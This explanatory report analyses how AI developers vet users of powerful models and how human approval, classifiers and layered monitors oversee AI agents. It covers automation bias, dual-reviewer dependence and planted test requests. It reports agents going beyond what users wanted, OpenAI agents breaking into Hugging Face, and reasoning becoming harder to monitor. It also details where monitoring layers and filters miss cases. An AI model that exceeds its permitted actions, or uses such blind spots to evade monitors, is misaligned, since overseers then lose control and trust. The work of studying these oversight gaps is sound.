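Fewer than 1% of the people the check refuses are malicious (18 out of about 2,018), so a refusal alone is poor evidence against anyone. The check still reduces the share of attackers from one in 5,000 applicants to about one in 49,000 approved users. Whether that is good enough depends on what the two attackers it approves can do. Two more spammers would hardly matter, but two people with a model that can write exploits for hundreds of unknown software flaws might do enormous damage.

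A stricter check could make things worse. If it stopped 95% of attackers but refused 10% of honest applicants, it would admit one attacker and refuse about 10,000 honest people. It would keep out one more attacker but also nearly 8,000 more honest users. In cybersecurity, many of those users would be defenders, and attackers might gain more from the flaws those defenders could have fixed than from one extra account.

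These figures assume that everyone applies once. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who applies ten times has about a 65% chance of getting in. If all 20 attackers did this, about 13 would get in instead of two.

Rules on reapplying strongly affect how well screening keeps out dangerous users. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, so ten attempts would take at least nine weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification. It has since begun to offer some people another attempt, but its support staff still cannot overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it.

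Allowing one retry is worthwhile on these assumptions. It would reduce the number of honest people refused from about 2,000 to 40 and raise the number of attackers admitted from two to about four. Further retries would keep helping attackers but would help very few honest people, because nearly all honest people would already have access.

Real attempts are not independent. An honest researcher who lacks the right certificate will probably fail again for the same reason. An attacker who reapplies under the same name gives staff another chance to notice something wrong. The 65% figure is more accurate for an attacker who uses a new identity each time. A developer therefore gains more from recognising returning applicants than from making everyone wait longer.

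### Fraudulent accounts in practice

Some groups keep coming back after they are banned. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's output. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, even though Anthropic did not sell access in China. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

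Anthropic competes with these companies and used the case to argue for export controls on chips, so its account is not neutral. It attributed the campaigns to them with "high confidence", based partly on technical data about the accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the accusations. Anthropic's account has some support from OpenAI, another American developer that competes with them, which told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also got around its restrictions, according to Just Security.

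Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it described as the routes most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The newer cyber tiers could attract similar fraud, because programmes that make exceptions for deserving people give dishonest applicants a reason to pose as them. The case does not show how well those tiers would withstand a similar effort.

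Identity checks also seem better at preventing mass abuse than rare but severe attacks. The campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account, so copying a model at this scale required thousands of accounts. If a stricter check had made each false identity cost $100, the campaigns would have needed $2.4 million for identities alone. Someone who wants help with a single cyberattack may need only one account, which would cost $100.

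OpenAI corrected a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and apologised. People who received an email about the error had to reapply. This suggests that OpenAI had approved some accounts without a valid check, but it did not say how many or report any misuse.

### How far banking is a guide

AI developers borrowed the idea of know-your-customer checks from banks, but they cannot count on the same results. The law generally requires banks to check their customers, so someone refused by one bank should face a similar check at the next. But people can download an open-weight model without an identity check, even after Anthropic has refused them.

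Monitoring is also easier for banks in some respects. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and a bank can sometimes freeze the money before it moves on. A request to an AI model may be a few lines of code whose purpose is unclear, and the developer cannot take back the answer. Even with these advantages, banks miss a good deal of money laundering.

Banks and AI developers are most alike in how they can use identity after something has gone wrong. A bank that knows who owns an account can help investigators trace money. A developer that knows who made a request can help investigators find an attacker, and it can also warn other developers and refuse that person in future. These benefits are the strongest reason for developers to copy banks' identity checks, because they don't require the developer to guess anyone's intentions correctly.

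### What the checks cost honest users

Security professionals have complained that the restrictions are too strict. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had experienced high refusal rates across frontier models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio welcomed Daybreak Blue for fixing a gap that he said had left Hugging Face's responders unable to use frontier models while dealing with a break-in by OpenAI's models.

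Blue can prevent this only for organisations that have already enrolled. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days, which is fast for a background review but slow for an organisation with an intruder in its network. Hospitals and utilities would do better to apply before they need help, though the smallest may have no one whose job is to do this.

Independent researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access but not for the higher tiers, however good they are. Anthropic lets small testing firms without formal accreditation qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, but a talented newcomer may have none of these.

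Researchers outside the United States can have additional trouble getting access. The academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and volunteer-run software projects, among others, to apply for subsidies. These lower the price but don't help applicants in unsupported countries.

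Checks also require people to give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. A security team's data may describe unfixed flaws, which would make it valuable to a thief. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This could reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring, though staff investigating a serious alert might still need to see what the customer wrote.

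### When someone else uses a vetted account

Even a perfect check of an applicant does not show who will be using the account a month later. A thief who steals an approved customer's login gets access without having to deceive the developer's staff.

Engineering controls can help here. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that individual members of OpenAI's programme must sign in with a passkey held on a hardware device, which a remote thief cannot easily steal. OpenAI set a deadline of September 1, 2026, and later extended it to October 1 for existing users.

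Software usually logs in with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen one might work for up to a week. On December 15, it will stop accepting long-lived keys at this tier.

These measures protect customers from outsiders, but they do not stop an approved employee from misusing the model or passing its output to others. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for other people, but this is only a contract term. Anthropic permits some security services for clients after a separate review, provided the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. This arrangement is stronger because the client does not need a login that could be lost or stolen.

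### A head start of a few months

Access tiers lose much of their value once anyone can download a comparable model. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months, an attacker whom every developer refuses can get similar abilities by waiting about that long. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

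A head start of a few months may still help defenders. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues that the best way to reduce the national risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt. OpenAI has reported 304 critical Linux flaws to the software's maintainers, along with proposed fixes. An attacker who gets a similar model four months later can exploit those flaws only on computers that do not have the fixes.

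How quickly developers approve defenders therefore matters almost as much as how well they keep attackers out. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, which is about an eighth of a four-month head start, but high demand has recently made reviews slower.

A head start helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that takes the same approach, giving vetted partners access to advanced models to prepare for biological threats. But a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days and update millions of computers overnight, whereas developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than four months. Access rules for biology would have to hold for years to give defenders a comparable advantage, and no developer can ensure that they will if another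 releases an equally capable model for anyone to download.

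## How well do people judge when asked to approve what an AI does?

Once vetting has determined who may use a model, human approval controls what the model may do. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's cloud servers asks permission to delete a storage volume it has classed as unused. An employee's review of that request makes the company safer only if she would have refused a bad one.

To judge a request to delete a volume, a reviewer needs to know what is on it and which programs still read it, and she needs enough competence to understand what she finds. She needs time to look, and the authority to refuse even if a manager is waiting for the job to finish. She also needs a reason to check carefully, because checking takes effort now and the harm from a bad deletion may fall on another team next month. Lacking one of these can cancel out the rest. An expert with full authority but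 only five seconds to decide will do little better than someone who cannot read the request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that write software, gives a similar list of reasons that including a person can achieve nothing: the person "sees too little, arrives too late", lacks the resources to check the work or has no power to stop it.

### How often people accept a wrong suggestion

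*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong suggestion. Approving a mistaken deletion is a commission error. The employee may also make omission errors if the agent asks permission only for actions it has classed as risky and she assumes that everything else is safe.

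*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

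| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These radiologists had information, competence and authority, so the experiment is strong evidence that those three are not enough to ensure good review. It is weaker evidence about how often doctors make such mistakes in practice, because the experiment used no real AI product and no patient was waiting for the result. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, which is probably more often than a hospital would tolerate from a product it had bought.

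*Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. They did much better than the radiologists, but the errors still led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The results of the two studies differ too much to quote any single figure for the reliability of human review.

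Attention explains part of the variation. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. An employee who approves an agent's requests between other jobs is in this position. Giving her nothing else to do creates another problem, because people are bad at watching for long periods. According to guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring.

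Reviewers also become less watchful when a system has a good track record. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for patient-safety staff, reports that people are less likely to question automation once they perceive it as reliable at least 70% of the time. A modern AI system can easily reach that level on routine work. The article also cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, among other sources, for the finding that people who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to over-relying on automation.

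People accept bad advice and also reject good advice, so making reviewers more suspicious would not solve the problem. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects evidence of both errors from the justice system. Police in London who were checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and in several places this raised the number of people in jail. The police were too trusting and the judges, on Green's reading, were not trusting enough, and both groups lacked the ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

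### Does adding a person improve the result?

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 of these studies, mostly of older systems that did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

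Both report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages expressed in standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread). A positive g means the combination did better.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination against the better of human or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People do better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. If results follow a bell curve, an effect size (g) of −0.35 means that about 64% of the better partner's results would beat the pair's average.

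The 2026 figure of −0.35 rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and the average mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality. The meta-analysis is also an example of AI work under light human review. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a "sanity check". The result matches the 2024 one, which people compiled in the ordinary way, and this offers some reassurance.

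These averages could mislead someone deciding whether to require approval, because a reviewer can lower overall accuracy and still prevent harm. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which ten are bad. A reviewer refuses half of the bad ones and, by mistake, 2% of the good ones. Without her, there would be ten errors. With her, there are about 25: five bad actions approved and about 20 good ones blocked. Her review lowers accuracy but halves the number of bad actions carried out. It is worthwhile if a bad action does more than about four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, which is plausible when the action is deleting a company's data and much less so when it is choosing a meeting time.

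### Which tasks suit human review

In the 2024 analysis, combining humans and AI produced gains when humans alone outperformed the AI, and losses when the AI outperformed humans. This is a problem for anyone who plans to keep human approval as a permanent safeguard, because the combination will produce losses on more tasks as models improve.

In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and studies with a division of labour may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding fits the example of the storage volume. The employee needs to know something the agent may not, such as that the finance department opens those files once a year for the audit, but she does not need to be better than the agent at running servers.

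Her job is also manageable because checking takes much less time than doing the work. She needs only a minute or so to look up when somebody last read the volume. A reviewer who receives 2,000 lines of new code may need almost as long to understand it as a programmer would need to write it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* summarises research in which people relied less on wrong answers when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. It argues that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait".

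Findings on explanations appear to conflict. Studies that Green cites found that explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions better, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* offers a way to reconcile these findings, reporting that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier. For example, a list of the last ten times somebody opened the volume gives the employee something to check, whereas a message from the agent that "this volume appears to be obsolete" does not.

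Human review suits tasks where the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, can verify the claim quickly, and is deciding something whose worst outcome would be much worse than a delay. It works poorly for predictions that nobody can check at the time, work the AI already does better, and long watches for rare events. Research on visual search has repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is a problem for approval requirements, which often exist to catch rare disasters.

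### Can a duty to review make things worse?

Green argues that it can. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them enacted or proposed laws, that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He found three approaches, and thinks that none of them works:

- Some policies restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automation, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can satisfy such a rule with an official who approves everything.
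- Others insist that an official has discretion to override the algorithm. But people's judgements about when to override are typically wrong.
- The strictest demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They usually expect officials to have the power to override, to understand how the algorithm works and to avoid relying on it. Green replies that officials often have the power already, that explanations have not helped much, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

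Green's second criticism is that these policies do harm because they reassure people. His example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores at sentencing. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with both. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. The court wanted the score to improve decisions without influencing them. Green points out that this is impossible, and that a score that may only confirm what a judge has already decided is useless.

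If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, Green recommends improving it or no longer using it. Guide 51 likewise puts a safer design ahead of instructions to the user.

He also objects that oversight rules move blame from the agency leaders who chose the system to front-line staff with little power over it. The same could easily happen in a company. If the agent deletes the wrong volume, the log will contain the name of the employee who clicked "approve", but not the name of whoever decided she should handle 200 requests a day.

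Good evidence supports the first charge, but it comes mostly from people who were judging predictions. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, whereas the employee can look up whether anyone uses the volume. Green also reports some contrary evidence. Staff who used a screening tool for child-neglect reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. The charge about false reassurance is harder to prove because it depends on what agencies would have done without the oversight rule. Some would have dropped a bad algorithm, and others might have run it with nobody checking.

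### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when Green criticised it. The European Commission's *Article 14* addresses some of his objections. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

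Article 14 covers the information, competence and authority a reviewer needs, but does not mention time or any incentive to review carefully. Awareness of automation bias may help a little. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, describes a flight simulation in which participants who had learned about the bias and been told to verify the system did better than others. That result is compatible with Green's point that training does not eliminate the bias.

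The Article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. However, this rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. Green's examples come from the same area and include an arrest in Detroit based solely on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

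Defenders of oversight can reply that all this is a reason to design it properly. A provider can make checking easier, give reviewers evidence as well as a recommendation, and test whether they catch errors. Green partly agrees. He does not want to abandon human review, but he would require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, then win public approval before using the algorithm. The main disagreement is over what to do without such evidence. Green would not allow the algorithm to be used in the decision. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, but it sets no error rate for the overseers and does not itself require anyone to measure one.

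### What a second reviewer adds

Requiring two people to approve an action should let fewer bad requests through. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad requests and they judge independently, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The actual figure is usually higher, because the second reviewer is more likely to miss a request that the first one missed.

Nuclear engineers have long had a way of adjusting for this. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, gave them a guide to estimating human error in power plants. Its method is called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate its formulas for dependence as a single equation. If *k* is the chance that a person fails when judging alone, and *a* is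 the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, then the chance of failing after the previous person has failed is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. One can think of *a* as the share of cases in which the second reviewer simply repeats the first one's mistake. With *k* at 10%, the results are:

| Dependence | *a* | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
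| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

At high dependence, the company pays for two reviewers and prevents less than half of the errors that one reviewer would let through.

The method is less precise than its decimals suggest. Yang and Park point out that the handbook documented no basis for its values of *a* and recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary new estimates from students running a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, *a* ranged from about 0.2 to 1, all above THERP's "moderate" level. These estimates may be too high, since each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and all eight were pairs in which somebody had failed at both actions. They also concern successive steps by the same operator, who is likely to repeat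 his own mistakes more often than a colleague would. Still, the results don't support assuming low dependence by default.

A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval is not independent, because the approval is evidence that the request is safe. She has less reason to search for a fault that a competent colleague apparently did not find. The first reviewer may also be less careful if he knows that somebody will check after him. The NRC guidance attributes dependence to a shared mindset and considers it likely when the checker stands next to the operator, the two know and trust each other, and the check does not involve a form.

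For reviewers of that kind, the guidance treats the second as at least moderately dependent on the first, and the third as at least highly dependent on the earlier two. If each reviewer alone would miss 10% of errors, adding a second would lower the share that everyone misses to 2.3%, and adding a third would lower it only to about 1.3%. Three fully independent reviewers would miss 0.1%.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second helps, but their judgments still aren't independent, partly because both see the AI's recommendation. In the flight simulation from *Check the box!*, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. Asking at least one reviewer to reach a view before seeing the recommendation would reduce that influence more directly than adding another reviewer.

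The other is that some bad requests are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 90% of them are obvious, and each reviewer misses only 2% of those. The remaining 10% look nearly identical to good requests, and each reviewer misses 82% of those. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 10%. But even if the two never speak or see each other's answers, they will both miss about 6.8% of bad requests, nearly all of them from the difficult group. A second reviewer with different expertise or access to different records might find some of these, but one with the same training and the same screen mostly will not.

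### Measuring reviewers with planted cases

A company can measure its reviewers' miss rate the way airports measure their baggage screeners'. Airports insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into some of the images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%, and record whether the screener notices. The screener learns immediately whether the item was planted.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The scores came from about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener whose score was one standard deviation better had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so the planted images do distinguish better screeners from worse ones.

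Scores on planted images also make all screeners look better than they are. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the planted images, perhaps partly because some planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. In earlier research at one airport, screeners said that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues found that scores at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or just more familiar with the pictures.

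Planting images should in theory also improve detection, because it makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback. The study did not test this, so its evidence supports planted images as a way to measure detection but leaves open whether they improve it. Planting may also have a side effect, because a screener who presses the button and is told that no image was planted might conclude that the bag is safe. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests.

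The same method could work for an AI agent's requests. The company would slip in requests that it knows to be bad, and its software would block any that a reviewer approved. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a minimally reliable score if the images were hard enough. At the airport's planting rate of 2.9%, a reviewer would have to handle about 3,400 requests to see 100 planted ones, which would take nearly 70 working days at 50 requests a day. If she missed ten of the 100, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, a wide range but far more useful than no figure.

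A company can also use planted requests to measure, rather than guess, how much its two reviewers' errors overlap. If it sends the same 100 bad requests through both reviewers, in the normal order and on the normal screens, the share that both approve directly estimates their joint miss rate. If the company expected 1% and found 6%, it would know that the second review added much less protection than it had assumed. It could then hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, or give the second reviewer different records, and repeat the test with new requests.

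## What happens to human review when AI works faster than people can check?

Planted requests can measure how well an employee reviews, but only if she still looks at the requests. An agent that takes 20 consequential actions an hour would ask for her approval 160 times in an eight-hour day, and a company may run thousands of agents. Companies have responded by involving people less directly in each action, so "human review" can now mean any of four arrangements.

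| Arrangement | When a person looks | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each action | Prevent it |
| Approval of selected actions | Before the actions that a rule or filter picks out | Prevent those actions |
| Live monitoring | After an alert, while the agent is still working | Stop the agent from doing more |
| Later audit | Days or months afterwards | Repair damage, warn victims and improve the safeguards |

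### Approval of every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

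Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers to find out how many dangerous requests people approve. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

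The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people protecting their own company's data. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated filter. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still approve about 59% of them.

Many users no longer reviewed every action their AI agent took. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

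The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they were good at spotting danger, because some probably just disliked the design. Users reviewing a plan also judge whether it matches what they want, which they know better than the agent does. Reviewing plans may therefore be a better use of their attention than reviewing commands, although an agent can depart from an approved plan.

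### Approval of selected actions

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. The agent can read files without asking, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can undo those edits. Most other actions go to a classifier. Its fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged.

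Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent.

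Auto mode is mostly an engineering control, because people have only a small part in it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only six of those. If Anthropic had added human review behind auto mode, the share of commands blocked would have risen only to 89.6%, at least if the reviewers were as tired of prompts as these testers were.

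Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense if the filter removes enough routine prompts for people to read the remaining ones properly, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

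### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Reviewers of finished code face the same pressure. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the main program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 to study 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI.

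| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

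These figures imply that the number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, but only because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention for careful work and simply approved the rest.

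The share of pull requests that developers merged into the main program fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems fair.

But these results do not show whether the quality of review stayed the same. The merge rate is a weak measure of review quality once software approves some of the changes, as it did at this company near the end of the study. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The figures leave out security holes that nobody has found, and people who read less code may find fewer of them. Developers may also have given the AI safer work.

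Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than new features, which grew 2.1 times. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

Even if quality did hold, human review may not be the reason. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for. Or human review may never have prevented many reverts, in which case halving the share of changes with written comments would have little effect on the revert rate. Human review could still matter for rare, severe faults, which would barely change the revert rate of a company that handles thousands of changes a month.

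This was one company with generous AI budgets, so its reviewers may be under more strain than those elsewhere. The evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", evidently people who run many agents. However, their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

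Reviewers may also be giving the least attention to the contributors who need it most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work by people alone. When reviewers do engage with AI-written code, the review can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

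### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and each takes 20 consequential actions an hour, for a total of 600,000. If a person needs one minute to review each action, the company needs 10,000 people reviewing at any moment. To cover every hour of the week with reviewers who work 40 hours a week, it would have to employ about 42,000 people, before allowing for breaks or holidays.

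If a filter sends only 0.1% of the actions to people, they have 600 an hour to review, which ten people can do. The company can easily afford ten reviewers, but safety then depends on the filter sending them the right actions.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, which is 60 an hour, and that the filter catches 90% of them. Six dangerous actions an hour go ahead without review, and the other 54 reach the reviewers. If the reviewers also catch 90%, they miss about five, so roughly 11 dangerous actions an hour get through. Better training or more staff could at best reduce this to six, because the reviewers never see the actions that the filter misses.

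The filter must also flag very few harmless actions, or it will overwhelm the reviewers. At the 0.4% error rate that Anthropic reported for its early version, 600,000 actions an hour would produce about 2,400 false alarms and keep 40 people busy. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous actions.

A second team could check a random sample of the actions the filter didn't flag. Ten people, each checking one action a minute, would find a dangerous one about once a week. That would be too slow to prevent much harm, but over several months it would give the company a rough estimate of the filter's miss rate.

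The ratio in a real system can be even more extreme. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system examined tens of millions of its coding agents' work sessions in five months and referred about 1,000 to people. That is at most one in 10,000, or about seven a day, and many of them came from deliberate tests. A team could review seven cases a day properly, but the number doesn't measure how many sessions the system should have referred and didn't.

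### Live monitoring at OpenAI

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI described a much larger version of this system, which it had expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It has four layers, each costlier to run than the one before, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*:

- Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
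- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
- An investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code to test what happened.
- For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the case with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Each layer can miss real cases. If each passed on 95% of them, only about 81% would get through all four. OpenAI has not published its actual detection rates. It sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the first did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the first layer recognises unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. But the second layer is also an AI model, so a problem that neither can recognise would still go unseen.

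The second layer also relies on the agent's written reasoning being informative. In its own tests, OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, compared with earlier models, The Stack reports in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The filter may therefore become less effective as the models improve, unless OpenAI finds other signs to watch.

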